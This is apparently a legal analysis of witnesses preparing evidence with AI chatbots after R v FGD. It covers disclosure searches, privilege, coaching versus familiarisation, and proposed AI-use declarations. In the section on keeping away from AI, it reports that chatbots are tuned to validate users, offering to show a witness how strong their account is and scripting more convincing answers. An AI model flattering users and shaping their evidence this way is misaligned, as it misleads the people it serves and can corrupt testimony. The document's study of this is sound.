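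Official guidance supplements the statute. The Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General's Guidelines on Disclosure* (2024), the edition current at the start of 2026, applies to investigators, prosecutors and defence lawyers. Abbot (2024), writing for a criminal defence firm, says it is meant to balance a suspect's right to a fair trial against a complainant's right to private life. The police may need private material to pursue a reasonable line of enquiry, but asking for it engages the complainant's rights. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Disclosure Manual* turns this into practical questions about what the investigator expects to find, how to get it proportionately, and whether the investigator can explain the need for it.

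Phones still matter in such cases. In separate guidance on messages and social media, the Crown Prosecution Service says it would be "rare indeed" for communications evidence not to feature in the cases it mainly has in mind. It tells prosecutors to advise the police to pursue that evidence if the police have not already done so. An officer can follow both sets of guidance by getting the relevant messages and leaving the rest of the phone alone. The rules may change, since the Home Office's *Modernising the Criminal Disclosure Regime* (2026), published on 14 July, is the government's response to two independent reviews that dealt with disclosure.

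The court's two observations about the download are in tension. When the Recorder made his order, the issue was where C had been at a particular time on one evening. A search in the spirit of *Bater-James* would have focused on location data, photographs and messages from that evening. C used AI years later, so a search limited by date would probably have missed the AI documents. They came to light because the order was so broad, which is what worried the judges.

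That does not show that the order was right, because whether a search is proportionate depends on what the court knew when it made the order. Proportionate searches will sometimes miss relevant material. The judges seem to have accepted this as a general rule, though they did not say what it would have meant for the defendant in *FGD* if nobody had found the documents.

The court's warning to complainants also means that known use of AI could be the reason for a search in later cases, whereas at Lewes the search came first and uncovered it. The fact that many people use chatbots would not justify inspecting every complainant's account, because *Bater-James* ruled out speculative searches of that kind. The police would need something more specific, such as an admission or a document.

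Complainants have an incentive not to mention that they used a chatbot, because volunteering this gives the defence a reason to ask for their records that it probably wouldn't otherwise have. The incentive is stronger if an admission leads to a broader search.

### A narrow request for chatbot records

Suppose that a complainant gave a recorded interview in 2024 and learned in January 2026 that the trial would start in March. The day before giving evidence, they tell the officer in the case that they have been practising with a chatbot. Whether the chatbot suggested answers is now a reasonable line of enquiry. A request along the lines of *Bater-James* might look like this:

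1. The police ask for conversations about the case or about giving evidence, in the one account the complainant has named. They ask for the complainant's prompts as well as the replies.
2. They limit the period to January 2026 onwards, and go back further only if one of those conversations refers to an earlier one.
3. The complainant opens the account with an officer present. The officer searches for words such as "court", "barrister" and the defendant's name, exports the relevant conversations, and records which searches were run.
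4. The prosecutor reads the export and gives the defence whatever passes the disclosure test, with unrelated personal details removed.

It matters that the officer runs the search. At Lewes, C chose the screenshots, and the defence could not tell what C had left out. If the complainant again chooses which conversations to hand over, the defence will reasonably make the same objection.

A full download would take longer and would include messages from friends and family, photographs, browsing history, health information and perhaps years of unrelated conversations with the chatbot.

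An export from a witness's chatbot account might be a better way to find out what they asked than a copy of their phone, because it is more likely to include the prompts and the dates. Chatbot companies usually keep conversations on their own servers, so the phone may contain only what the user saved or the app stored. At Lewes the police downloaded the entire phone, and the appeal judges still did not know what C had typed.

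Even a narrow search is intrusive. People tell chatbots things they might otherwise tell a counsellor, and a search for "court" will find conversations about fear and sleeplessness along with any rehearsal of answers. Most of the personal material would be irrelevant to the evidence, but someone in the police or the CPS would have to read it to find that out.

The narrow request could also fail. The complainant might have deleted conversations or used a second account, or the coach might have been a person, as the defence in *FGD* suspected. If there were evidence of any of these, the police could take another step, such as searching the complainant's emails for phrases from the suggested answers. They would need a reason for each step, and might never get as far as copying the whole phone.

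Defence witnesses are less exposed to this, although the court's discouragement applies equally to them. Unlike the prosecution, the defence has no duty to hand over material that damages its own case. A defendant might also be able to claim litigation privilege, which protects confidential documents made mainly for a court case. Osborne Clarke's *AI tools and privilege in the UK* (2026), written mainly about civil disputes, says it is reasonably likely that conversations with a closed AI system could qualify. A complainant would find it much harder to claim this privilege because they are not a party to the case.

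### Whether typing into a chatbot makes it public

The court cited no authority for its warning about "open AI" and did not define the phrase. It probably meant free public chatbots in general, not the company OpenAI. The warning resembles a remark in the Upper Tribunal's 2026 immigration decision *UK v Secretary of State for the Home Department*, which lawyers usually call *Munir*. The tribunal said that uploading confidential documents to "an open-source AI tool, such as ChatGPT" places them on the internet in the public domain. It contrasted such tools with "closed source" ones such as Microsoft Copilot.

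The terminology is confusing because open-source software normally means software whose code anyone can obtain, and ChatGPT's is not available in that way. The Law Society Gazette explains that the tribunal was distinguishing freely accessible systems from private ones.

*Munir* was mainly about lawyers who had cited cases that did not exist. One of them had also put emails to clients into ChatGPT to improve the wording and uploaded Home Office decision letters for it to summarise. The tribunal considered that such conduct breaches client confidentiality and waives legal privilege, the right to keep communications with a lawyer out of evidence. As Osborne Clarke point out, nobody had asked the tribunal to decide whether privilege had been lost in any particular document, and its decisions do not bind the High Court.

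There is good reason to doubt that the remark is factually accurate, because text typed into a chatbot does not appear on a web page for anyone to read. In *When You Upload, What Have You Disclosed?*, a guide for barristers, Fields argues that what an AI tool does with a document should change how lawyers read *Munir*.

On the other hand, many providers' terms let them train models on what users enter, or review it for abuse. Osborne Clarke therefore think the High Court might distinguish giving text to a company from publishing it to the world, or might borrow a strict rule from patent law, under which telling even one person who is free to use the information makes it public. Privacy settings complicate this further, since two users of the same chatbot may have agreed to different terms.

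Senior judges have been more careful than the tribunal. The official guidance for judges from October 2025 tells them to treat public AI tools as "capable of making public anything entered into them", which is a precaution and not a finding that they do. In his speech *Legal professional privilege in the Age of AI* (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, 22 April 2026), Sir Colin Birss, the Chancellor of the High Court, said that exchanges with public systems "do not appear to be confidential", but that there may be more to say about the precise facts. He added that, on any view, users cannot assume that what they enter stays confidential.

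An American court went further in *United States v Heppner*, where federal agents had seized 31 documents recording a fraud defendant's exchanges with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. The judge held that the exchanges were not confidential, partly because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to train on users' inputs and share them with third parties, including the authorities. The decision does not bind English courts, and American rules on privilege are different.

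None of these rulings decides whether a witness who types their own account into a public chatbot has made it public. English lawyers do not seem to have found a ruling that does. Capital Law's *AI and waiver of legal professional privilege*, which was online in September 2026, still relied on *Munir* and the Chancellor's speech.

The answer matters less for a complainant than for a lawyer, because a complainant owes no client a duty of confidence and their conversation with a chatbot was probably never privileged. Birss tested this by asking ChatGPT whether he could sue a builder for breaking a window. The exchange looked just like a new client consulting a lawyer, and with a real lawyer it would have been privileged. But in 2013 the Supreme Court refused to extend that privilege even to accountants advising on tax law, and Birss said that anyone wanting to extend it to AI would have to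 deal with that decision.

The police can ask for the records whether or not they count as public. A finding that they were public would not let a newspaper name the complainant, because the Sexual Offences (Amendment) Act 1992 protects complainants' anonymity for life. The more realistic danger is that a company holds an intimate account of an alleged rape on terms the complainant has never read. A secure tool would reduce that danger, but it would not reduce the risk of coaching. The officer in *Gibson* used Copilot, which the tribunal gave as an example of a safe system.

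## Whether witnesses should prepare with AI at all

Most lawyers who have written about *R v FGD* agree with the Court of Appeal that witnesses should avoid AI, though they differ on how strictly. Hardly anyone has argued that witnesses should prepare with it. There is still a serious argument for doing so, because complainants in rape cases wait a long time for trial and get little help with cross-examination, which many dread.

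### The case for keeping away from AI

Dechert is the strictest, telling witnesses not to use AI at all when preparing to give oral or written evidence. Peters & Peters says solicitors should tell witnesses not to "rehearse, refine or test" their evidence with AI, and should keep a record of the warning. Bond Solon's *Court of Appeal warns that AI use by witnesses may amount to* is narrower. It warns witnesses against using AI to prepare the "substance" of their evidence, but accepts AI on a neutral topic as part of witness familiarisation. Bond Solon sells witness training, which competes with free chatbots, so it has an interest in which uses are allowed. But Slaughter and May's *AI as witness coach*, a law firm's note, also describes the ban as covering the substance of evidence.

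The main reason for witnesses to avoid AI altogether is that conversations drift. A witness might start by asking a chatbot what re-examination is, then ask when a barrister would use it, mention something they fear the defence will raise, and paste in a paragraph of their statement to show what they mean. They may not notice when they stop learning about courts and start working on their evidence. Simmons & Simmons' *Court warns of witness coaching by AI* (2026) describes a real risk that witnesses will turn to AI "without realising they are breaking the court's rules". A witness at home has no equivalent of the detailed ethics note that shows barristers where familiarisation ends.

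Proctor adds that developers tune chatbots to validate people, so a witness who asks whether their account stands up will hear that it does, and may get a script that makes it sound more convincing. The opening of the AI documents fits this description, because the AI offered to show C how strong and consistent their account was before it had written the summary. Proctor also warns that a chatbot may draw on generic past examples and mix other people's facts with the witness's own.

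Preparing with AI can also harm the witness. The Court of Appeal warned of a wider search of their phone or accounts. Simmons & Simmons also expect barristers to start asking about AI in cross-examination whenever a witness performs well, and think a judge who finds that a witness used AI as a coach is likely to exclude the evidence entirely or give it far less weight. Their view on exclusion goes further than *FGD*, where the court mentioned exclusion only for an extreme case and expected a jury to hear C's evidence at the retrial. But the barrister's question could do damage even if the judge excludes nothing. A complainant who answers yes must explain their use of a chatbot to the jury, and one who prepared only with the Witness Service may still come under suspicion for being articulate.

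Most of this advice comes from firms writing for people who have lawyers. Peters & Peters suggest putting the warning in engagement letters and evidence-preparation checklists. Simmons & Simmons suggest that nervous witnesses have familiarisation sessions under a solicitor's or barrister's supervision. A company director in a commercial dispute can easily get both, but a complainant in a rape trial has no solicitor in the case, so they sign no engagement letter, and nobody is likely to pay for their familiarisation sessions.

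### The case against a warning on its own

By early December 2026 there was no sign of a public statement on *FGD* from the Victims' Commissioner for England and Wales or from Rape Crisis England & Wales, the charity that represents specialist support centres. Proctor came closest to a dissent, saying that telling clients not to use AI "is unlikely to solve the problem", but it recommended warnings that would rule out almost everything C did. The argument below therefore rests on what victims' organisations and officials have said about delay and support, and is not their position on AI.

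The wait for trial is long. In 2025 rape cases took an average of 424 days to complete after reaching the Crown Court, not counting the police investigation or the charging decision, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Specialist rape courts rolled out across the country* (2026). Rape Crisis England & Wales' *Living in Limbo* (2025) gives an average of 499 days for adult rape cases and 284 for other types of crime. The two averages for rape cases probably cover different cases or periods, so they do not show that waits have shortened.

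The Ministry of Justice's *Courts data* (2026) reports 80,829 open Crown Court cases on 30 June 2026, more than twice the 38,341 at the end of 2019. In the three months to June, a quarter of Crown Court trials were "ineffective", meaning they did not go ahead as planned and needed a new date. Solicitors Journal's *Court backlog figures show ongoing challenges* reports that at the end of March, over 22,000 cases had been open for more than a year, including over 5,000 for sexual offences.

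A complainant has to prepare again each time a trial is postponed. According to Rape Crisis England & Wales, one in three rape trials in 2024 was postponed at least once, compared with one in ten in 2015. The charity cites the case of Nia, whose trial went ahead on its seventh date, more than six years after she first went to the police. She said that for each date she went through her statement and had weeks of sleepless nights.

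During the wait, complainants may hear little about what cross-examination is like. Claire Waxman, then London's Independent Victims' Commissioner, reported in *Witness Preparation and Pre-trial Support in London* (2025) that victims felt unprepared for it. One victim of stalking who had no support beforehand said it "felt like going into combat or war". The services that arrange court visits sometimes offer practice questioning on neutral topics, but only when a courtroom is free, and staff often have to rush it. Parliament has created a duty on the CPS to offer adult victims of rape a meeting before trial. Yet in November 2025 Rape Crisis England & Wales was still calling for witnesses to have introductory meetings with the prosecuting barrister, which suggests that witnesses cannot count on one.

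Waxman, now the national Victims' Commissioner, said in written evidence about jury trials that many victims would choose a trial by judge alone over waiting years for a jury, if those were the only two options (Victims' Commissioner, 2026). People who would give up a jury to avoid that wait are unlikely to avoid a free chatbot because of a warning.

Limited evidence suggests that survivors of abuse already use chatbots. eWeek's *ChatGPT as a First Step in Reporting Organised and Ritual Abuse* (2026) describes survivors contacting British support services after using ChatGPT. The Nation (2025) reported that some sexual assault survivors in the United States turn to AI because they lack other support, and that they expect privacy. At the time, a court order in a copyright case required OpenAI to keep all ChatGPT queries, regardless of what it had promised users. Neither article establishes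 how many survivors use chatbots this way, or how many of them are preparing to give evidence.

The argument is that complainants need help preparing for court, official services meet only part of that need, and a chatbot is free and available at any hour. A warning against using chatbots takes away that help without replacing it. Some complainants will obey and go into court less prepared, while others will keep using chatbots without telling anyone.

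The comparison with the defendant strengthens this argument. Neither side may coach its witnesses, but the defendant, unlike the complainant, has a barrister who has read the papers and can explain the case against them. The Law Commission has recommended that complainants have independent legal advice and representation when a court considers using sensitive evidence such as therapy notes, and the then Victims' Commissioner, Baroness Newlove, backed its report. Even then, complainants would not have a lawyer to prepare them for cross-examination generally.

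But this is an argument for more help, not necessarily for AI. Waxman's answer was a session with a trained support worker, along with written guides and videos. If every complainant could have that, there would be much less reason to tolerate chatbots. *FGD* also does not show that poor support drives people to AI, because the judges did not record what other help C had received. C may have had plenty of help and still wanted to know what the barrister would ask.

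The September 2026 reforms may shorten the wait. The government promised fixed dates for rape trials, a specially equipped courtroom in every Crown Court within two years, and a pilot of a single point of contact for victims. Rape Crisis England & Wales welcomed the reforms. The announcement includes nothing specifically on preparing people for cross-examination.

### Coached, or rehearsing alone?

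It is not obvious that the ban on coaching covers a witness who prepares with AI, though people who want witnesses to avoid AI usually start from that ban. *Momodou* involved a trainer and organised sessions. No rule stops a complainant from imagining the barrister's questions or writing out possible answers without a trainer. If a chatbot is just a more capable notebook, C was also rehearsing in private.

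The comparison with a notebook is flawed because a notebook contains only what its owner has written in it. C had 24 questions with answers attached, which the Court of Appeal assumed software had written. Under *Momodou*, a witness's evidence should be, as far as practicable, uninfluenced by what "anyone else has said", even in informal conversation. Although software is not "anyone", an answer it suggests can have the same effect as one suggested by a person. The witness can learn which parts of the account look weak, or pick up a phrase and later mistake it for their own.

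The judgment supports this reading, although the judges did not state it. Lady Justice May wrote that coaching is not permitted "by any means". In deciding the appeal, she asked which parts of C's evidence the documents could have affected, not whether anyone had broken a duty. That makes sense if evidence can be coached without anyone being at fault. It would also explain how the court could treat the documents as coaching without criticising C.

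Nobody argued the opposite, however, so a lawyer in a later case could still say that a witness alone with a chatbot was only rehearsing. That argument would be strongest if the witness supplied all the substance. Suppose a witness types in ten of their own questions and has the chatbot read them out in random order, without commenting on the answers. A barrister who did that with a witness would break the Bar's rule against rehearsing evidence, but the rule binds barristers, and nothing from outside has entered the witness's account. This is hard to see as coaching, though it would certainly fall within the court's advice not to use AI.

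If coaching is a matter of outside influence, a lawyer friend who goes through likely questions with a witness can influence them just as much as a chatbot can. The court will probably never hear about that conversation, but a chatbot often leaves a record, which Lady Justice May counted in favour of a fair trial in *FGD*. Complainants without well-informed friends may therefore be more likely to get caught, even if what they did was no worse.

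### Sorting eight prompts

The table applies the existing distinction between familiarisation and coaching to eight prompts a complainant might type. No court has considered these prompts. Read literally, the Court of Appeal's advice would discourage all eight.

| What the witness types | Sorting | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Who sits where in a Crown Court?" | Allowed | This is ordinary familiarisation, and a Witness Service volunteer would answer it. |
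| "What can I do if I don't understand a question?" | Allowed | Prosecutors should explain this to witnesses anyway. |
| "Cross-examine me about an imaginary trip to the cinema." | Allowed, if the topic stays neutral | The witness practises being questioned, on facts unlike those of the case. |
| "What do barristers usually ask when the defence is consent?" | Doubtful | The question contains no case facts, but the witness may fit the answer to their own case. |
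| "Summarise my police statement." | Doubtful | Witnesses may reread their statement, but a summary leaves things out and changes the wording. |
| "Here is my statement. What will the defence ask me?" | Probably forbidden | The questions would show the witness where the account looks weak. The court did not decide whether questions without answers are coaching. |
| "Which parts of my account look inconsistent?" | Forbidden | This invites the adjustment of evidence that *Momodou* was meant to prevent. |
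| "Write my answer if they ask why I didn't leave." | Forbidden | The chatbot would supply the evidence itself, as in the AI documents. |

A witness can have a good reason to ask for a summary. Waxman describes a victim who found the recording of their police interview so upsetting that somebody had to turn the screen away. A complainant like that might well prefer a page of notes. But a summary could turn "I think it was about eleven" into "it was eleven", and the witness might then remember the more certain version. Reed Smith make a similar point about *Godwin*, the civil case in which witnesses said they had used ChatGPT only to tidy their statements. Once AI has been involved, a court may be unable to separate "cosmetic assistance from substantive influence". Waxman proposes letting victims read a transcript instead, which spares them the recording and keeps their own words.

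Reasonable people will disagree most about the prompt asking what barristers usually put to complainants. The information is general and much of it is public. A chatbot's list of typical questions falls between what prosecutors may tell complainants about the defence and the speculation about particular questions that prosecutors must avoid. Proctor's warnings would rule the prompt out, since one is not to ask a chatbot "what you will be asked". This table marks it as doubtful because a witness who reads the list and closes the app does little harm, but one who starts typing replies is rehearsing.

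The sorting also depends on each prompt standing alone, which it may not, because some chatbots carry information over from earlier conversations. A complainant who discussed the case with a chatbot last year might ask it a general question today and get an answer about their own evidence.

Few witnesses will remember eight categories of prompt and the reasons for them, so advice to the public needs to be simpler. Legal Aid NSW's *Using generative AI in the legal system*, guidance from the Australian state of New South Wales, sets rules by type of document. People must not use AI for the content of affidavits, witness statements or character references, but may use it for submissions. These rules are easy to follow, but they do not help someone preparing to answer questions aloud.

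Wong (2026), in a presentation for Tech Safety Canada, comes closer to a rule that witnesses could use. Wong says support workers should explain the privacy risks to survivors who use AI, discourage them from sharing personal details, and encourage "generic prompts only". The rule is meant to protect privacy, but it also suits evidence. A witness told to type nothing about the case could still ask about the courtroom, practise on the cinema trip and get used to the idea of hostile questions, but could not upload their statement or ask for answers. One weakness is that the rule still allows the question about what barristers usually ask. It also conflicts with the Court of Appeal's wider advice, so a police officer could not safely recommend it unless prosecutors or the courts had approved it.

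### A tool that explains only procedure

An official chatbot limited to court procedure might seem to address both sets of concerns. Similar tools for victims exist elsewhere. NOVA, an American victims' organisation, lists one called EVVA that answers common questions for police departments, such as how to get a police report or check the status of a case. A court version could use text approved by judges and prosecutors. If a user began describing the alleged offence, it could stop, explain why and give them the number of a person to call. Human trainers have much the same duty under *Momodou*.

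That would prevent most of the drift, if the tool reliably refused to discuss the facts, and most of the flattery, because it would never assess anyone's account. It would still go against Dechert's advice to avoid AI entirely, and the wording of *FGD* would also be an obstacle. Without an official statement that the tool was acceptable, the defence could tell the jury that a complainant who used it had prepared with AI.

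Waxman's safeguards for face-to-face sessions would be useful for the chatbot too. They include keeping the facts of the case out, designing the sessions jointly with judges, prosecutors and the criminal bar, and offering them to witnesses for both sides. Judges and prosecutors would also agree how to describe the sessions in court, so that jurors do not mistake them for coaching. If the legal profession had helped to design the chatbot and judges had a standard explanation of it, a defence barrister would find it much harder to criticise a complainant for using it.

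Who runs the tool matters too. People will type things about the alleged offence even if they are told not to. If the CPS kept those messages, prosecutors would have to check complainants' private remarks for disclosure in every case. The Witness Service would be a better operator, although its records could still be relevant. The operator could avoid the problem by offering a fixed menu of questions and no text box. The tool would then be close to an ordinary web page, and Waxman has already proposed one with a short guide to cross-examination and a video, neither of which needs AI.

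Whether the tool would meet complainants' needs depends on how much it could cover. C's documents were about the night in question, consent and the physical evidence. A tool that explained only where people sit would not have helped C with these subjects, and C could have opened another chatbot instead. The tool would be more useful if it also explained how cross-examination works, why a barrister may suggest that an honest witness is lying, and what it feels like to be asked the same question repeatedly. The CPS does not regard explaining cross-examination as coaching. Practice questions on neutral subjects would also help. But the court in *Momodou* wanted a lawyer to run or supervise sessions by outside agencies, and it is unclear whether supervising the design of a tool would be enough.

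Human sessions on the model Waxman prefers would do more. In Quebec, where victims' centres developed a preparation programme with prosecutors, vulnerable adults get two or three sessions and children up to seven or eight. Early evidence suggests that fewer victims drop out and that they understand the law better, particularly the children. London would have to find the money and staff with both clinical and legal knowledge, and Waxman accepts that the current service could not add one-to-one sessions to its existing work. A chatbot that explains court procedure could be a cheap supplement, especially for someone whose trial has been rescheduled and who has forgotten what the volunteer told them a year ago.

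A tool that only explains procedure would be a poor substitute for company, because it would not provide the kind of attention that may be part of why people confide in chatbots. The AI documents, for example, began by checking on C and asking C to have someone with them. A specialist supporter can provide that attention, if the complainant has one, but three Rape Crisis centres closed in the year before *Living in Limbo* came out.

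## Whether witnesses should have to declare AI use

A court could also require witnesses to sign a declaration of whether AI produced or shaped the content of their evidence. Supporters think this is necessary because judges and opposing lawyers often cannot tell from the evidence alone whether AI was used. Critics think the existing checks are enough, since witnesses confirm that their written statements are true, the parties disclose relevant documents, and barristers cross-examine.

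The civil courts have gone furthest with this argument. The Civil Justice Council (CJC), the advisory body whose consultation the Court of Appeal mentioned in *FGD*, has since made a definite proposal.

### The February proposal

The Civil Justice Council agreed in January 2025 to set up a working group on lawyers' use of AI, according to its project page, *Use of AI in preparing court documents*. The judge Sir Colin Birss chaired the group. It published its interim report, *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents*, on 17 February 2026 and invited responses until mid-April.

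The group did not want new rules for lawyers' own documents. A barrister's written argument, for example, would need only the name of the lawyer taking professional responsibility for it. Legal software increasingly has AI built in, so lawyers may find it hard to say when they have used AI. The group also feared that declarations would lead to more questions and delay.

It was stricter about witness statements for trial. In a civil trial, these serve as evidence-in-chief, as Simmons & Simmons point out, and the rules require them to be in the witness's own words if practicable. Under the proposal, the witness's lawyer would declare that AI had not generated the content, including by "altering, embellishing, strengthening, diluting or rephrasing the witness's evidence". Transcription would be exempt.

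The declaration would hardly have changed what witnesses may do. The White Book, a standard guide to civil procedure, already said that the own-words rule generally seems to rule out using generative AI in drafting. The declaration would have required someone to confirm that the rule had been followed.

The interim report was less clear about small corrections. It listed grammar checks among the harmless "administrative uses" of AI. But it also said that a lawyer who used AI to improve the grammar of a statement for the business courts would seem to go beyond what those courts' stricter rules permit.

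### Objections to the declaration

The Association of Personal Injury Lawyers (APIL) agreed that trial statements should be in the witness's own words and that AI should do no more than correct spelling and grammar. Legal Futures' *Declarations on AI in witness statements “would reduce efficiency”* reports that APIL still opposed the declaration. APIL expected "satellite litigation", meaning expensive arguments about the declaration instead of the claim. It preferred guidance. Its president called a declaration about lawyers' use of AI "overkill" because lawyers already answer for the documents they submit.

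APIL's members would have had to make these declarations, so they had an interest in avoiding them. But the association also raised a problem with any version of the rule. Witnesses often rely on other documents when they write a statement, and AI may have produced some of those. Someone describing an accident at work might check the date and sequence of events in a company report without knowing that AI had written it. They would sign the declaration honestly, but the other side might later find traces of AI in the statement and accuse them of lying.

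The CJC published an update on the responses on 30 June, according to Reed Smith. Legal Futures reported that respondents broadly agreed that lawyers' documents needed no new rules, but had "different views" about witness statements. Some feared that AI could reshape evidence without anyone noticing. The working group recognised that many of these concerns predated AI, and said it had to consider carefully whether statements of truth, disclosure and cross-examination were sufficient. Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council consultation highlights concerns over use of AI* (2026) adds that the group was exploring whether any form of disclosure would "enhance, rather than complicate" the administration of justice.

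Lawyers could tell witnesses what to say long before chatbots existed, but a lawyer who does so risks their career and usually leaves a record. A witness using a chatbot at home has no professional duty and often does not know there is a rule.

### The final report

The CJC's final report, published on 29 October 2026, kept the declaration but moved it from the lawyer to the witness and changed the wording. A witness of fact, who gives evidence about events rather than expert opinion, would declare that they had not prepared the statement with an AI tool that has "generated or influenced its substantive content" (quoted in Legal Futures, *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use" to court*, 2026).

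"Influenced" is broader than "generated". It would probably cover a case where a chatbot wrote none of the statement but told the witness which parts of their account to emphasise.

The declaration would not bar any particular tool, according to *Report addresses AI use to prepare documents in UK civil proceedings* (Carolino, 2026). The working group said it focused on "the result of such use, not on the use itself". A witness who dictated a statement to an AI transcription program could sign the declaration, but not if they then asked the program to make the account more persuasive.

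This approach will not go out of date whenever a company releases a new product, and it does not require anyone to declare a spellchecker. However, witnesses must judge for themselves whether AI influenced what they said. That is manageable if they can compare their first draft with the final version, but much harder if they talked the events over with a chatbot before writing anything down.

Experts would make a different declaration. They may use AI in their work, but if it has generated or influenced the substance of a report, they would have to say so in enough detail for the court and the other side to test the evidence. The interim report cited a survey by the training company Bond Solon in which 20% of 525 expert witnesses said they had used AI in that role. It also cited an American case, *Kohls v Ellison*, in which an expert drafted a report with AI and accidentally submitted misinformation.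 Treating experts differently makes sense because an opponent who knows how an expert reached a conclusion can check the method, whereas a witness of fact gives evidence from memory, which nobody else can check by repeating the work.

The working group proposed the lightest rules for lawyers. It rejected any general duty on them to declare AI use or name the tools, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use* (2026). Lawyers' regulators would issue guidance, and a new practice direction (instructions that supplement the court rules) would explain how existing duties and sanctions apply to AI. A lawyer giving evidence as a witness of fact would have to make the same declaration as anyone else.

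The final report deferred the question of people without lawyers, who were outside the working group's remit, and recommended that the CJC and the civil rule committee consider guidance for them "as a matter of urgency". In February the group had said that discouraging them from using AI would be undesirable, since AI can help them get access to justice. It thought a declaration might at least alert the court to possible errors, though people might ignore the requirement.

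None of this is binding yet, as far as the public record shows. The CJC can only advise, and the Civil Procedure Rule Committee would have to write the practice direction and change the rules on experts. It is unlikely to have done so in the five weeks to early December. *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use* (So, 2026) reported on 9 November that a judge had told experts to be open about using AI, and described this as in line with the CJC's recommendation. Some judges may therefore ask for openness before any rule requires it.

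### Two civil cases from 2026

*Godwin v Godwin*, the case with the missing original drafts, was a dispute over what should happen to a body after death. Neither side had a lawyer, according to Doughty Street Chambers' *The dangers of using AI to assist with witness statements*. Reed Smith reports that the judge did not accept that people ordinarily call ChatGPT "a digital assistant", as it was described in the case. He also saw no compelling reason for technically sophisticated witnesses to use it when standard spellcheckers exist. The second point seems a little harsh, because many people now paste text into a chatbot out of habit.

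The October declaration would not have helped the judge much, even if it had applied to people without lawyers. The defendant and his former wife said that ChatGPT had only tidied their statements, so they would presumably have signed it, and the judge would still have had no drafts to compare. A duty to keep the first draft would have been more useful. The CJC's working group similarly warned in February that statements prepared with AI could mislead unless lawyers had to keep notes or recordings of their interviews with witnesses.

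In *UAB Business Enterprise v Oneta* (March 2026), Laimonas Jakstys, a businessman seeking reinstatement as a director of Oneta, wore smart glasses while giving evidence through a Lithuanian interpreter. The judge noticed that he paused for a long time before answering, the Law Society Gazette reports. When the glasses came to light, the judge ordered him to take them off. A few questions later, while the interpreter was translating, a voice began speaking to him from his mobile phone.

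Jakstys denied that anyone was feeding him answers and said his calls were to a taxi driver. *High Court*, a Legal Futures news report, quotes the judge as finding him "untruthful" about the glasses. She also found that other people had drafted his witness statement. She rejected both the statement and his answers in cross-examination, as Bristows explain.

In *Oneta*, which is often mentioned alongside *FGD*, the voice on the phone seems to have been a person's, and the reports do not say that AI supplied any answers. The case is still relevant because it shows the limits of a declaration. Jakstys in effect denied wearing a working earpiece while the judge was looking at it, and someone willing to do that would probably sign a false declaration too. The judge caught him by watching him, and was helped by luck when his phone spoke aloud.

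Critics of declarations can fairly cite *Oneta* as an example of existing safeguards working, but a declaration would mainly affect honest witnesses who do not know the rule. They would learn from reading and signing it, before giving evidence, that a chatbot must not shape their account. In February, the working group expected people without lawyers to use AI in this way, often without understanding the risks or intending to mislead.

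### Court rules abroad

The Civil Justice Council (CJC) looked briefly at other countries and found no consensus. The closest match to its own proposal is the New South Wales Supreme Court's Practice Note SC Gen 23. According to the CJC's summary, every affidavit or witness statement must include a statement that AI was not used to generate its content. AI is allowed for written submissions, but the author must verify that every citation exists, is accurate and is relevant. In exceptional cases, a party can ask permission to use AI for an annex or exhibit to a witness statement, and must give details of the proposed use. The CJC's final report did not recommend making parties in England and Wales apply for permission.

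Singapore leaves more to the judge. Its guidance allows people to prepare court documents with AI and does not require lawyers to disclose this in advance, but the court may ask a user to declare that they have followed the guidance.

Some American courts ask for far more detail. In the Northern District of Texas, anyone filing a brief prepared with generative AI must disclose this on its first page. In the Eastern District of Pennsylvania, Magistrate Judge José Arteaga requires lawyers and people representing themselves to identify the tool, explain how they used it, mark the passages it generated and certify that they have checked every citation. That kind of rule is aimed at invented cases, which a judge can detect by looking up the citations, but a judge cannot check a witness's memory in the same way.

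All these rules apply to documents. As the CJC describes them, none covers a witness who practises answering questions with a chatbot after signing a statement, or without giving one. Singapore's approach would be the easiest to adapt, because the court can ask about AI use whenever the answer matters.

### Applying the civil model to *FGD*

A declaration attached to C's account would not have disclosed the AI documents. On the information before the Court of Appeal, C used AI long after the recorded interview. If C had declared at the interview that the account was made without AI, that would have been true, and C had no later statement to sign.

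Civil cases have the same gap. A witness could sign the CJC's declaration in March, rehearse with a chatbot in June and give evidence in July without having made a false declaration. The ban on coaching would still apply, but the declaration would not reveal the rehearsal.

*FGD* gives some support to the critics too, because the Court of Appeal trusted the ordinary trial process to deal with the documents. But the defence barrister had already cross-examined C without knowing that the documents existed. Cross-examination is a poor way to discover AI use, though it is a good way to test use that the barrister already knows about.

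A direct question might have worked better. C mentioned AI when asked about the documents, but only after the download had revealed them, so this does not prove that C would have mentioned it earlier. If C had, the prosecution could have obtained the conversation and given the relevant parts to the defence before cross-examination began. The trial might have started a day or two late, and the jury could have heard about the documents in the usual way. The defence might still have asked for a stay, but the judge would have considered one set of documents before cross-examination rather than an unexpected discovery halfway through it.

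### What a criminal version would need

For written statements, the criminal courts could borrow most of the CJC's wording, but the witness should not be the only one to sign. Police officers often write statements for witnesses. In *R v Gibson* it was the officer who used Copilot, so the victim could presumably have declared truthfully that they had never touched it. The two declarations might read:

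- **Witness:** "No AI tool suggested, added to or changed my account of what happened."
- **Officer:** "I did not use AI to write or reword this statement. If software transcribed it, I have checked the transcript against what the witness said."

The CJC noted in February that no general civil rule requires a lawyer to verify an automatic transcript. The second sentence of the officer's declaration addresses that gap. A transcript that leaves out the word "not" could damage a rape case more than any amount of grammar correction.

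A witness does not sign a recorded interview, so an officer could instead ask whether the witness has already talked about the events with a chatbot, as some survivors of abuse do before they contact any service. If C had done this before the interview, the Court of Appeal would have found it harder to call the evidence-in-chief uncontaminated. A complainant who hears the question in their first interview may think the officer doubts them, so it would be better to ask it near the end and explain that the police ask everyone.

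The question put to witnesses before they give oral evidence is the part that would have made a difference at Lewes. "Have you used AI?" is too broad, because a witness who had only asked a chatbot for the court's address would have to say yes. The CJC's test of influence also works poorly here, because witnesses may not notice the influence, but they can say what they did. A prosecutor might ask, "Since your interview, has any person or AI tool gone through your evidence with you, suggested what you might be asked, or helped you with answers?"

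That wording also covers coaching by a person, which the defence in *FGD* suspected. The prosecutor could ask the question at the meeting before trial, where someone already takes a note, and again on the day of cross-examination. If the cross-examination is recorded before the trial under section 28, the witness would answer before the recording. The prosecutor should also tell witnesses not to consult AI overnight if their evidence runs into a second day. C found the screenshots at home between two days in court, and another witness might well use such a break to ask a chatbot how the first day went.

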